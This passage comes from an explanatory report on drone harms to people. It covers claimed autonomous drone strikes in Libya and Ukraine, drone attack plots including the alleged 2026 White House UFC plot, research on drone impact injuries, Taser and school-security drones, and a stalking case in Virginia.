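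The passage is two or three sentences long and does not say whether any Kargu-2 was operating without a pilot when it attacked, or whether one killed anybody. Its statement that the retreating forces were "remotely engaged" could equally describe piloted drones. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. STM has good reasons to say so, but the panel published nothing that contradicts him. The report is good evidence that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode reached a battlefield in 2020, but it does little to show that the mode killed anyone.

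#### Chasiv Yar, 2024

The claim about Ukraine is more definite, but its source is weaker. On 10 June 2026 a report emerged that Ukrainian forces had tested a group of ten drones near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones had a mode called "Terminator" in which they cut their communication links, searched for targets with onboard software, and killed Russian soldiers without a human approving the attacks.

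The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy may know exactly what his drones did, but he may also want to advertise it to customers. There is no public wreckage, video or casualty list to check his account against. According to the journal, the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of autonomous weapons against people. But the Libyan report came five years earlier, so the test would be a first only in that someone has openly claimed the kills.

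If the 2024 test happened as described, it would be more serious in one respect than anything else on record, because the software would have been searching for people. It would also have taken place in a heavily fought-over town, against an enemy army, so it would be a different kind of act from hunting civilians in Kherson. Whoever switched on the mode would have chosen where the drones searched, but could not have checked the person each drone found.

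#### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best documented of the three. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), Andrew Kramer of The New York Times reports that operators chose the station and left the software to find an object there, most likely a propane tank.

The drone never reached one. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that it failed to steer around a building near the gas station and exploded close by. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, the 19-year-old student, who had been running away. Nothing in either account suggests that the software had detected or selected any of the three.

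The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed some of the evidence. It identified the computers that reporters photographed in two similar drones as its Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and that students and start-ups use for robotics. Nvidia says that it does not sell the device in Russia but that resellers stock it. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

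The module alone is weak evidence of autonomy. Nvidia's small computers have been found in several kinds of Russian weapon, and Ukrainian intelligence reported the same model in a new cruise missile in August. A missile may use one only to navigate. The claim of autonomy therefore still depends on the target-recognition code that Ukrainian officials say they read on an unencrypted module.

Only the Ukrainian side has described the code. Ukrainian air defence commanders, forensic investigators and drone experts, who have had access to the wreckage, all support the account, but Ukraine has a strong interest in publicising an autonomous Russian weapon. The reconstruction is still probably right, because investigators had more than one airframe to learn from. Similar wreckage had appeared before July, and Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones over the city since May (Meduza).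 The case would be much stronger if Ukraine published the code or let an independent laboratory examine the module.

Experts who accept the account still disagree about how to describe the machine. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". That is a fair description of how this type of autonomous weapon works. People choose the categories of target and the place, and the software finds an example. A propane tank at a civilian gas station is a civilian object however the software classifies it, and the operators had sent the drone there. According to local air defence officials, Russia has also used the drones against military recruitment centres.

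#### A map drawn by a human

In September 2026, TechRadar reported that a NATO-backed drone in a Swedish test had chosen its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn (Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Much as in Zaporizhzhia, a human chose the place and software chose the target.

How well a human-drawn area protects civilians depends mostly on where it is. A boundary around a test range, or around part of a battlefield that civilians have left, can make it unlikely that the software will find a civilian there, but a boundary around a gas station in a city does not. The map can also be out of date by the time the drone arrives, because people move. The boundary therefore guards against a drone wandering off, but only partly against it hitting the wrong person inside the area.

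### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

Campaigners and researchers had predicted something worse long before these episodes. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and released in November 2017, showed palm-sized drones that recognised faces and autonomously killed politicians and students. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, warned that one person might attack with many armed autonomous drones and that terrorists could repurpose commercial systems.

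Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in December 2017 that the film's plot needed several unlikely things to be true at once. For instance, governments would have to mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, and there would have to be no effective defence against them.

Nine years on, there is evidence for each side. Cheap drones now come off production lines by the million, people use them to chase individual civilians, and the skills have spread online to armed groups far from Ukraine. Ukrainians now hang nets over roads and fly interceptors, but defences are still patchy. However, there is no public evidence that a drone has recognised a particular person's face and killed them without a pilot. Face recognition software still makes many mistakes from the air, and the best of it has needed a workstation rather than a computer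 that fits on a tiny drone. Away from the battlefield, attackers have so far failed far more often than they have succeeded.

Russia found enough human pilots to hunt people one by one on a large scale. The most mistaken assumption in the warnings was that this would have to wait for machines that could do it unaided, because pilots would be too scarce or too reluctant. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians in October 2026, a relatively quiet month for them.

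Autonomy could still make this worse. Pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, which gives both armies a reason to replace them. Some experts also make a humanitarian case for autonomy, arguing that a weapon that can detect what it is about to hit, even imperfectly, is safer than a bomb or shell that falls on whatever is beneath it. That argument has some force when the alternative is a glide bomb, but it is much less convincing for small drones, because the pilots in Kherson could see their victims clearly. Software could spare civilians only if the people who configured it wanted it to, and they could also set it to target anyone who moves.

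### How much of the harm is autonomous?

Autonomous weapons account for a very small part of the documented harm to civilians. If the reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, three civilians died in an attack in which no human picked the exact target. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians in Ukraine that month. Even if the UN monitors included the three deaths in that figure, those deaths would be less than 3 per cent of it.

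Terminal guidance probably steered the last few hundred metres of some of the other attacks. A pilot still chose the victim in those cases, but had less chance to call off the attack at the last moment. Nobody has counted these attacks. The UN sorts weapons by range and type, and its monthly figures don't record whether a person or software was steering.

Investigators will probably undercount autonomous killings, because a drone that transmits nothing leaves no video like the footage from Kherson. Small Wars Journal says it leaves no operator logs either, and without them investigators would struggle to check whether an attack was lawful or who ordered it. To prove their case in Zaporizhzhia, investigators needed an unencrypted computer and several unexploded drones. If an army encrypted its modules, the next case could be much harder to prove.

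## How likely is a drone attack on people away from war?

There is no public evidence that software chose the target in any drone attack or plot away from war. An attack on a crowd in a peaceful city is a real possibility, but the figures police quote most often, for drones near stadiums and over New York, are poor evidence of how likely it is.

The risk varies from place to place. Some criminal groups already use armed drones against the police. In April 2021, for example, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel injured two Mexican federal police officers with an explosive drone, according to Crime in America's *How Long Before Criminals Start Attacking Cops With Drones?*, a blog article that relies on press reports. In countries with less violence, most recorded cases are arrests.

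### Plots and attacks from 2011 to 2025

The table lists the best-known cases away from the battlefield, as Paterson and Khalil describe them.

| Date | Intended target | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The Pentagon and the US Capitol | Arrest of Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to use three explosive drones |
| 2018 | Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Two explosive drones flew, and Maduro survived |
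| 2021 | Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at home | Explosive drones attacked the house, and he survived |
| 2024 | The Pride parade in Phoenix, Arizona | Arrest of a teenager inspired by Islamic State |
| 2024 | A power station in Nashville, Tennessee | Arrest of one man |
| October 2025 | Elected officials in Belgium | Authorities stopped the plot |
| November 2025 | Not stated (Queensland, Australia) | Seven arrests; police found one drone with an explosive device mounted on it |

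Only the attackers in Venezuela and Iraq flew armed drones at anyone, and they had more resources than a lone extremist. Paterson and Khalil link the first attack to defectors from the Venezuelan military and the second to Iraqi insurgents. Of the plots that police stopped, the Queensland one seems to have been the furthest along, because officers found 20 kg of explosive material and homemade guns as well as the armed drone. The Nashville plot was aimed at a building, so it is weak evidence of the danger to people.

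Paterson and Khalil don't mention autonomous targeting in any of these cases. Their accounts are only a sentence or two long, so they could have left it out. But they argue in the same paper that AI is making drones easier to misuse, and a plot that relied on AI would have been their best example.

### The alleged plot against the White House fights

In the most serious recent case, US prosecutors allege that eight men planned to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones and rifles. The Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) staged the event, UFC Freedom 250, on the South Lawn on 14 June 2026. None of the men reached it, and no court has yet tested the allegations that follow.

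Late on 10 June, police visited the Danville, Ohio, home of Tycen Proper, 19, after a tip from his mother. His parents said he was about to leave to meet people he knew from the internet. He had recently spent about $3,000 of his graduation money on camping gear, food, ballistic plates, a shotgun, a rifle and a lot of ammunition, according to WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026). Investigators interviewed him the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he admitted planning to attack people at the UFC event but also said he was not going there to shoot people.

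The Justice Department alleges in *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* that the group meant to detonate drones over one side of the arena so that the crowd would flee, and then to shoot "high value targets" as they ran. Proper said the members had begun talking around March and that the more serious ones had moved to an encrypted chat. The intended victims included President Trump, Vice President Vance, Israel's prime minister and Elon Musk, according to the department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*. The men's grievances included government corruption, data centres and the Trump administration's handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

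#### How far the drones had got

The evidence about the drones consists mostly of messages. Abraham Alvarez, whom the FBI considers the planner, allegedly wrote that he had one drone and was working on more. On 7 June, a week before the event, Michael Thomas allegedly wrote that $1,300 would pay for the drones and the explosive charges and that the group needed the money quickly. Daniel Eskridge allegedly proposed teams totalling 15 people, including five drone operators, but prosecutors have charged eight people.

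The FBI arrested two more men, William Falkner and Jordan Rincker. According to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*, Falkner had experience building and flying drones and allegedly discussed arming them. Rincker allegedly accepted a 3D printer from Alvarez to make drones. He also allegedly sent another member $100 for petrol to drive from California to Washington and pick up "the drone operator" on the way. Prosecutors describe drones that people would fly and never mention drones that would choose their own targets.

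After the first charges, the trade site DroneXL pointed out that prosecutors had described no confirmed explosive drone, and the later charges don't describe one either. Agents who searched Rincker's home and storage unit listed guns, 3D printers, printed gun parts and body armour, but no drone or explosives. The indictment alleges that the men conspired to provide explosives and drones, among other things, but a conspiracy charge concerns what people agreed to do and doesn't require them to have finished building anything.

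Agents did, however, seize rifles, pistols and ammunition from several homes, and Proper allegedly had thousands of rounds. If the plan had worked as prosecutors describe it, bullets would probably have killed most of the victims. The group could have attempted a shooting without any drones.

It is unclear how close the men came to carrying out an attack. Falkner and others allegedly called off the "work trip" after the first arrests, but Chandler Scaggs, allegedly one of the intended snipers, still wanted to go and arranged another lift. Dominick Gerace, the US attorney in charge of the case, said it seemed "pretty likely" that somebody was driving to Washington to do something. Scaggs's lawyer contrasted the seriousness of the charges with his client's "naivety, lack of sophistication, and judgment", according to Salina Post's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026).

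#### Where the prosecutions stand

On 9 July 2026, a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted all eight men for conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and conspiracy to murder a federal official or commit murder on federal territory, which carries up to life. Proper and Scaggs pleaded not guilty on 16 July, and Judge Edmund Sargus set their trial for 14 September, according to ABC News' *2 of 8 men charged in thwarted attack on UFC cage-fighting show* (2026). Not all of the other six had arrived in Ohio by then. The court is likely to try all eight together, so the trial was unlikely to start in September.

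### Thousands of illegal flights, very few threats

Police and sports officials usually illustrate the threat with counts of illegal flights. Cathy Lanier, the head of security at the National Football League (NFL), told police leaders in May 2026 that the league records more than 2,800 drone violations over its games each year, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026). That is about ten for each of the 272 games in a regular season. At the same meeting, a deputy chief of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) said there were about 23,000 illegal flights a month over the city in June and July 2025. Multiplying that figure by 12 would probably overstate the yearly total, because there are likely fewer flights in winter.

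During the 2026 football World Cup, after a $250 million federal grant for counter-drone equipment, the authorities seized more than 700 unauthorised drones in the 11 US host cities. Officials treated each one as a potential threat, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). There were no reports that anyone had turned any of them into a weapon, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026). At least one operator in the Dallas area has since reportedly faced federal charges.

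Micheal Torphy, an assistant section chief in the FBI's Unmanned Aviation Section, told police chiefs that about 99.5 per cent of the drone operators the FBI encounters are "careless and clueless". He said these are the only people caught by Remote ID, a broadcast that the law requires from many drones and that gives the drone's identity and position and its operator's location.

If that share held for New York's summer flights, about 115 of the 23,000 each month would involve somebody who was not merely careless. This is only an illustration, because Torphy was counting people rather than flights, and his figure was a remark, not a study result. Most of the 115 would probably not be attacks, and would include flights by smugglers, voyeurs and hobbyists who knowingly break the rule. Officers would still have to find these flights among roughly 750 illegal ones a day.

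Torphy's estimate also leaves out operators who were never found. In 2024 officials reported about 350 drone intrusions over 100 US military sites, and after weeks of investigation they could not identify the operators. Some of these intrusions may have had innocent explanations. Some of the "mystery" drones reported over American cities and bases in late 2024 and early 2025 turned out to be research flights authorised by the Federal Aviation Administration, according to War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College. Detection equipment also misses some drones. In 2026 the software at the University of Tennessee's stadium failed to detect one hovering over the field during a sold-out concert.

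### The police warning and its critics

The Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank that studies policing, published *A Clear and Present Danger* in September 2026. The report drew on the May meeting and on answers from 269 law enforcement agencies. The forum's director, Chuck Wexler, wrote that nobody should mistake "the absence of an attack for the absence of a threat", and compared the situation to the failure of imagination before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He pointed to the World Cup seizures as a sign of how common illegal flying had become, even in the country's most closely guarded airspace.

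SmarterArticles argues that the counts mostly measure rule-breaking. New York bans nearly all drone take-offs and landings without a permit, so a tourist filming the skyline from a park adds one to the 23,000, just as a terrorist would. In a city of more than eight million people, where camera drones are cheap, a strict ban that many people ignore would probably produce a large count. The post also notes that Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, supported the report. That doesn't make the report wrong, but it is relevant when police leaders are asking for more equipment.

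The critics are right that the number of illicit flights is a poor measure of the risk of attack. If the NYPD made permits easier to get, that number would fall without making anyone safer. But SmarterArticles accepts that so much illegal flying makes a hostile drone harder to spot, so police have good reason to want fewer careless flights even if almost none of them is dangerous.

Wexler's point about absence is also logically correct, and we can estimate roughly how much the absence of attacks proves. According to SmarterArticles, the police report acknowledges that the United States has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been a constant 18 per cent since the Pentagon plot of 2011, the country would have had about a 5 per cent chance of going 15 years without one (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). A yearly chance much above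 18 per cent is therefore hard to believe. But the absence of attacks fits a yearly chance of 10 per cent quite well, and one in a thousand even better. It is also weaker evidence about the future if drones have made attacks easier.

The warnings don't help much in choosing between these figures, because they give no dates and so can't be proved wrong. John Miller of the NYPD told a Police Executive Research Forum meeting in 2019 that drones kept him up at night, and Jessica Tisch, New York's police commissioner, said the same in 2026. The subtitle of the forum's *Drones* (2020) includes the phrase "wake-up call" about malicious attacks. Wexler thought an attack in the United States was only a matter of time, and so did Chris Raia, the FBI's deputy director, who worries most about a lone attacker, according to Small Wars Journal's *FBI Warns Battlefield Drone Tactics Are Coming Home* (2026).

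Officials sometimes pass on warnings that prove unfounded. In March 2026 the FBI told police in California that Iran might launch drones at the state from ships offshore. In *The Drone Threat to America's Cities*, Stodder (2026) concedes that the intelligence was unverified and that there was no evidence of a plot. He still considers the wider threat real and American defences "nearly nonexistent".

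The list of plots supports the police view much better than the list of flights does. Police in the United States, Belgium and Australia uncovered at least five alleged plots involving explosive drones between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, another attempt in one of those countries within a year or two would not be surprising. An attempt that injures people is much less likely, because police stopped all five plots before a drone took off. The chance that a given spectator will be hurt at a given match is tiny.

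### Are plots rising?

Paterson and Khalil support their claim of a sharp rise in violent drone plots with a list of cases but no yearly totals. Besides the cases in the table, they mention far-right extremists who targeted a Pennsylvania power station with drones in 2020, and a PhD student in Britain who was arrested in 2023 for building drones for Islamic State. Together, excluding flights that only scouted a target, there was one case in 2011–2015, two in 2016–2020 and six in 2021–2025. These totals don't include the White House case.

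The increase supports Paterson and Khalil, but it rests on only eight cases. If the risk had been the same in the last two periods, chance alone would have put at least six of the eight cases in the later one about one time in seven. Paterson and Khalil also chose these cases as illustrations, and recent ones are easier to find. In 2022 the FBI said it was tracking several plots to arm drones but did not name them, so the true total is higher than any public list.

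Part of the rise has a more ordinary explanation. Far more people own drones than in 2011, so someone planning an attack today is more likely to include one, and plots involving drones can become more common without an increase in plots overall. The White House group may be an example, since it had guns and ammunition and had barely started on the drones.

### Does AI help an attacker more than a 3D printer?

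Paterson and Khalil argue that 3D printing does more than AI to bring drone attacks within reach of amateurs. They say AI may make more capable attacks possible, but few plotters could build autonomous navigation. Consumer 3D printers are easy to buy, and hobbyists share designs that others can modify.

That argument is convincing if the plotter has to write the software himself, but a shop-bought drone comes with flight assistance, and Paterson and Khalil themselves say that AI reduces the skill an operator needs. He doesn't need a printer to get an aircraft either, so printing helps mainly with modifying one.

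The criminal cases offer mixed evidence about the roles of 3D printing and automated flight. The British student allegedly used a 3D printer to make his drones, while no prosecutor in these cases has described a plotter relying on autonomous flight. But police can seize a printer, whereas flight assistance is built into the drone and unlikely to be listed as evidence. In the White House case, the printer that Alvarez handed over is not known to have produced a drone. If the charges are accurate, the group had to find a skilled operator and arrange for somebody to drive across the country to collect him, which suggests that pilots were harder to find than parts, a shortage that better automation would ease.

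Dan DeBree, who teaches at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service, is more worried about AI. In Texas A&M's *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026), he describes a scale of drone autonomy from level 0, full manual control, to level 5, where software completes the mission and avoids obstacles without human help. He thinks new drone technology is spreading very quickly to cartels and domestic terrorists, and that someone with some technical skill could arm a commercial drone without much difficulty.

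His examples of armed drones come from Ukraine, where soldiers have military supplies and plenty of practice. The American plots suggest that arming a drone is harder than he implies. An attacker with a printer and an autopilot still needs explosives. The White House group had a planner, money and at least one experienced drone builder, but it had no confirmed armed drone a few days before the event.

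## Can an unarmed drone injure or capture a person?

Most recorded injuries from unarmed drones are minor, though a few have been severe. Companies have proposed or installed drones meant to disable a gunman, but nobody has reported one doing so.

### Injuries that reach hospitals

Khan and Brown (2021), in *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children*, searched a US federal database of injury reports from a representative sample of emergency departments. They found 26 children hurt in incidents involving drones between 2010 and 2019, all of them from 2015 onwards. The national total must be higher, because the database covers only some hospitals and the search relied on words such as "drone" in brief case notes.

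Drones struck 17 of the 26 children. Most of the others hurt themselves while chasing a drone or trying to get one back. One boy threw a broom at a drone stuck in a tree, and the broom hit him in the face. The only child to break a bone was a 13-year-old who jumped off a roof to fetch his drone. Cuts were the most common injury, with 11 cases, and 15 children had injuries to the head or face. Hospitals admitted only two children, a toddler with a cornea cut by a drone and a girl who had swallowed a drone's battery.

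Khan and Brown summarise studies of patients of all ages, which found that about 2 per cent needed to be admitted to hospital. In one of these studies, 49 per cent of patients had cuts to the hand or fingers.

Doctors have also published a few much worse cases. One drone fractured a 13-year-old's skull, another ruptured a nine-year-old's eye, and an adult suffered extensive eye injuries when propellers hit his face. These reports show that such injuries can happen, but not how often. Two of them may describe the same child, since both involve a nine-year-old with a ruptured right eye.

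Khan and Brown don't mention any deliberate attack, but the notes are too short to rule one out. The figures are best read as a record of accidents.

### How much energy is too much?

The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) limits how hard a drone may hit a bystander if it fails in flight, with different limits for different categories of drone. The lightest, up to 0.55 pounds (250 g), need no impact test. A heavier drone may fly over people only if its impact would cause a less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy.

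A looser limit of 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules, applies to drones that stay away from open-air crowds. They may fly over closed sites where everyone knows about the flights, or pass over other people without lingering. eCFR's *Category 3 operations*, the official online text of the rule, still listed this limit in June 2026. In all these categories, the FAA bans exposed rotors that would cut a person's skin. Drones with a full airworthiness certificate fall under separate rules.

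A drone's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. At 15 metres per second, a 0.25 kg drone carries ½ × 0.25 × 15² ≈ 28 joules, and a 0.9 kg drone carries about 101. The heavier drone doesn't necessarily exceed the looser limit, even though its energy is about three times 34 joules. The limit concerns the injury that a rigid object would cause by transferring 34 joules to a person, and a drone transfers only part of its energy. Some goes into bending its arms and snapping its legs, and the drone often keeps some as it tumbles away.

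Bending also makes the collision last longer, which lowers the force. If a person's head stops a 1.2 kg drone flying at 15 metres per second in 2 milliseconds, the average force is about 9,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. If stopping the drone takes 10 milliseconds, the average force is 1,800 newtons. *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation* (Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues, 2016) cites impact tests in which the smallest force that fractured a skull was 8,809 newtons.

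Researchers at ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, hit a crash-test dummy with a DJI Phantom 3, a common camera drone, and with pieces of wood and steel of the same weight. Each object weighed about 1.2 kg and was travelling at 15 to 16 metres per second. *Release of ASSURE's Ground Collision Severity Research* (Lawrence, 2017) reports the results. The injury risks are estimates based on car-crash research.

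| Object | Energy at impact | Risk of neck injury | Risk of head injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 136–140 J | 11–13% | 0.01–0.03% |
| Wood | 157–163 J | 63–69% | 99–100% |
| Steel | 155–164 J | 61–72% | 99–100% |

The drone carried about 15 per cent less energy than the other objects, far too little to explain the gap in risk. An older method, based on debris from missile tests, gave the same drone a 98 to 99 per cent chance of killing a person with a blow to the head.

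### Tests on dummies and human bodies

ASSURE's next, much larger study, *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021), tested 16 drones and other objects weighing between 0.34 and 6 kg, including loose batteries and wooden blocks. It included 133 impact tests on complete crash-test dummies, 155 on a simpler apparatus and 41 on human cadavers. Of the cadaver tests, 33 used drones.

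The researchers borrowed their injury measures from the car industry. The simplest is the head's peak acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g). The head injury criterion, or HIC, also takes account of how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = t × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration in g over a period of t seconds. Researchers use whichever period of up to 15 thousandths of a second gives the highest result. An average of 100 g for seven thousandths of a second gives 0.007 × 100,000 = 700, the limit in US car-crash tests. At 200 g, the head would reach that limit in little more than one thousandth of a second. A separate measure for the neck combines the force along the neck with the force bending it.

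Drone impacts did less damage than these measures predicted. In 17 of the 33 drone impacts on cadavers, the head's acceleration exceeded 198 g, which the team had earlier treated as the point where skulls begin to fracture, but only one skull broke. A Phantom 3 travelling at about 22 metres per second, with roughly 270 joules of kinetic energy, left a 13 cm crack in the forehead bone. Seven other impacts by the same model at that speed caused no fracture.

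By the HIC, five of the impacts each had more than an 85 per cent chance of fracturing the skull. If that had been right, the chance of at most one fracture in the five would have been about one in 450. Stark, Willis and colleagues (*Human Response and Injury Resulting from Head Impacts with Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2019) also concluded from the cadaver tests that car-crash measures overstate the risk from drones.

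Concussion is the largest unknown in these tests, because doctors diagnose it partly by asking a patient questions, and the autopsies could reveal only gross injuries such as broken bones. By the measures used in football and car safety, most of the drone impacts were strong enough to cause a concussion. The sample was also small, with only four bodies used for all 33 impacts. A drone like the Phantom 3 seems unlikely to break an adult's skull, but it could well leave somebody concussed.

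The dummies introduce an error in the other direction. In four matched tests, the dummy's head accelerated on average 40 per cent less than the cadaver's. A safety test using a dummy could therefore underestimate the blow and then overestimate the injury it would cause, and the two errors may not always cancel out.

The FAA's limits don't guarantee a harmless impact either. When a wooden block hit a dummy's head with 25 foot-pounds of energy, the HIC was 1,333, nearly twice the car-crash limit. By car-industry estimates, the chance of a serious head injury at that level is more than 30 per cent. The rule allows impacts nearly that severe only where fewer people are likely to be underneath.

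### Weight matters, and so does where the drone hits

Heavier drones are much more dangerous. Campolettano, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, dropped three DJI models from 5.5 m onto a dummy's head. The estimated risk of a serious neck injury stayed below 10 per cent for the 1.2 kg drone, but the median risk for the 11 kg drone was 70 per cent.

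The team also had a certified pilot fly the drones into the dummy, and these impacts were mostly milder. At its top speed of 18 metres per second, the 11 kg drone would carry more than three times the energy it had in the drop tests. Yet the load on the dummy's neck was less than a quarter of the median from the drops, because only one of the drone's eight arms hit the face, and it broke off. A piece of propeller stuck in the dummy's skin. With the 3.1 kg model, the pilot hit the abdomen once and the shoulder once, but never the head.

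Luck therefore plays a large part. In the ASSURE tests, moving the point of impact by about 5 cm and tilting the drone slightly cut the head's acceleration by 73 per cent. Someone who deliberately flew a drone at a person would have little control over such details, especially if the person moved. But causing cuts takes no precision, and the hospital records show that cuts are the most likely result.

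Most people hit by a light camera drone would get a cut or a bruise. The worst realistic outcome is probably the loss of an eye, which the energy limits were not designed to prevent. Propeller guards reduce that danger, and the ASSURE researchers considered them critical for flights over people.

### Can a drone catch or hold somebody?

Well-documented cases of a drone netting or tying up a person are very rare, if there are any. Small drones are badly suited to holding people because they have little force to spare beyond what keeps them in the air. A 1 kg drone that can produce thrust equal to twice its weight has about 10 newtons to spare, roughly the weight of a litre of water, so almost anybody could pull free.

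A larger drone can lift a person, but carrying a willing passenger is much easier than seizing someone who struggles. Companies that want drones to stop people have therefore turned to electric shocks, chemical irritants and collisions.

#### Axon's Taser drone

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later Rick Smith, chief executive of Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, announced that the company had begun developing drones armed with Tasers. He argued they could incapacitate a gunman within seconds. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, quotes him calling for a public discussion of how to introduce non-lethal drones ethically.

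Axon had an ethics board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), the board had reviewed a more limited proposal for a police Taser drone and considered the broader new plan dangerous. Before the announcement, it pleaded with the company to pull back. Many members thought Axon was "trading on the tragedy of the Uvalde and Buffalo shootings".

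Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to Axon's plan to station drones in schools and other possible targets and to surround those places with cameras that could stream live video. The cameras would have put everyone there under surveillance every day, even if no attack ever came.

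Axon halted the project, but Smith did not abandon the idea. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company had since bought a maker of military drones. Smith's vision for the technology still included a fictional scenario in which a Taser drone prevents a shooting at a daycare centre.

#### Drones in American schools

Another company, based in Austin, Texas, has taken a similar idea into schools. It appears in press reports under two names, Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, says the idea came from conversations with Ukrainian soldiers, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025).

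The drones are stored in locked boxes around the building. When a teacher raises the alarm, remote pilots fly them towards the attacker, so a human chooses the target. The pilots can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram the attacker, which WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* (2026) lists as "kinetic energy hits". The Washington Times (2025) also mentions flash-bang grenades.

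The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that at least nine schools would have the drones in the new school year, three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported in January that the Florida drones should be operating by the end of March, but workers were still finishing the installation when students returned after the summer. By then Deltona High School, near Orlando, had 40 drones for about 1,800 students, according to the reporter Katie LaGrone.

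Supporters' best argument is speed. A gunman can kill many people before the police arrive, and a drone already in the building could distract him while students escape. Using a drone also puts no officer in the line of fire. Marston compared the service to "having a SWAT team in the parking lot ready to go", without the cost. But the promised time of 15 seconds to reach an attacker is still a target, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026), though some reports present it as something the drones can already do.

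Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, calls the use of drones against school shooters "yet-unproven" and describes a demonstration in which they flew around a mannequin. The mannequin could not shoot back, hide among students or close a door, as a real shooter could. Von Quednow (2026), in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, places the drones within a billion-dollar school-security industry, which has a financial incentive to promote new products to frightened parents.

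The Washington Times gives the school drones' weight as 4 to 6 pounds (1.8 to 2.7 kg). At 10 metres per second, the heaviest would carry about 136 joules, as much as the Phantom 3 in the comparison with wood and steel. The Phantom's fairly mild result is a poor guide to the injuries these drones could cause, because they are sturdy enough to smash windows and would probably bend less. Most people would accept the risk of breaking a gunman's bone, but the risk is harder to justify if the alarm is false or the pilot mistakes a fleeing student or a plain-clothes officer for the attacker.

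American law does not ban such drones outright. A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone that carries a "dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission, but the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings. Police drones are also subject to state laws, which vary. North Dakota's 2015 law barred police from arming drones with lethal weapons, but not with less-lethal ones such as Tasers and pepper spray. By 2026, Florida and Georgia were paying private companies to put less-lethal drones in schools.

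Georgia's trial runs until June 2027 unless the state finds more money. School shootings are so rare that nine schools will almost certainly finish the year without one, so the trials are unlikely to show whether a drone can stop a gunman. They could still show how often false alarms occur, how quickly the drones reach a crowded corridor and whether pilots can tell an attacker from everyone else. Those results would be worth publishing before other states pay for the system.

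## How are drones used to watch, follow and harass people?

Being watched or followed by a drone can make a person afraid to go into their own garden, even if it causes no physical injury. Convictions seem to be rare, partly because the victim can see the drone but not the pilot. A case in Virginia shows how much work it can take to link a drone to its pilot.

### The Rockingham County case

Lynlee Thorne lives with her partner and children on a small, isolated farm in Rockingham County. According to The Harrisonburg Citizen's *What happens when a drone stalks you?*, a drone first appeared over the property in late summer 2020 and kept coming back. Once it hovered low enough to see into the house and tried to land on the front porch. Thorne called the police, who said they could do little because they had no way to find out who was flying it. The flights stopped a few months later.

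In early June 2024 a drone began appearing again, sometimes five times a day. It watched Thorne mend a fence, followed her through her orchard and followed her children as they played. It came within 20 feet (6 m) of her and hovered outside the windows. The family covered the windows with sheets and went outdoors only when they had to. Thorne painted a sign in letters four feet high telling the operator to stop, and she threw rocks and a hammer at the drone. When she aimed a BB gun at it, it repeatedly flew at her and backed away.

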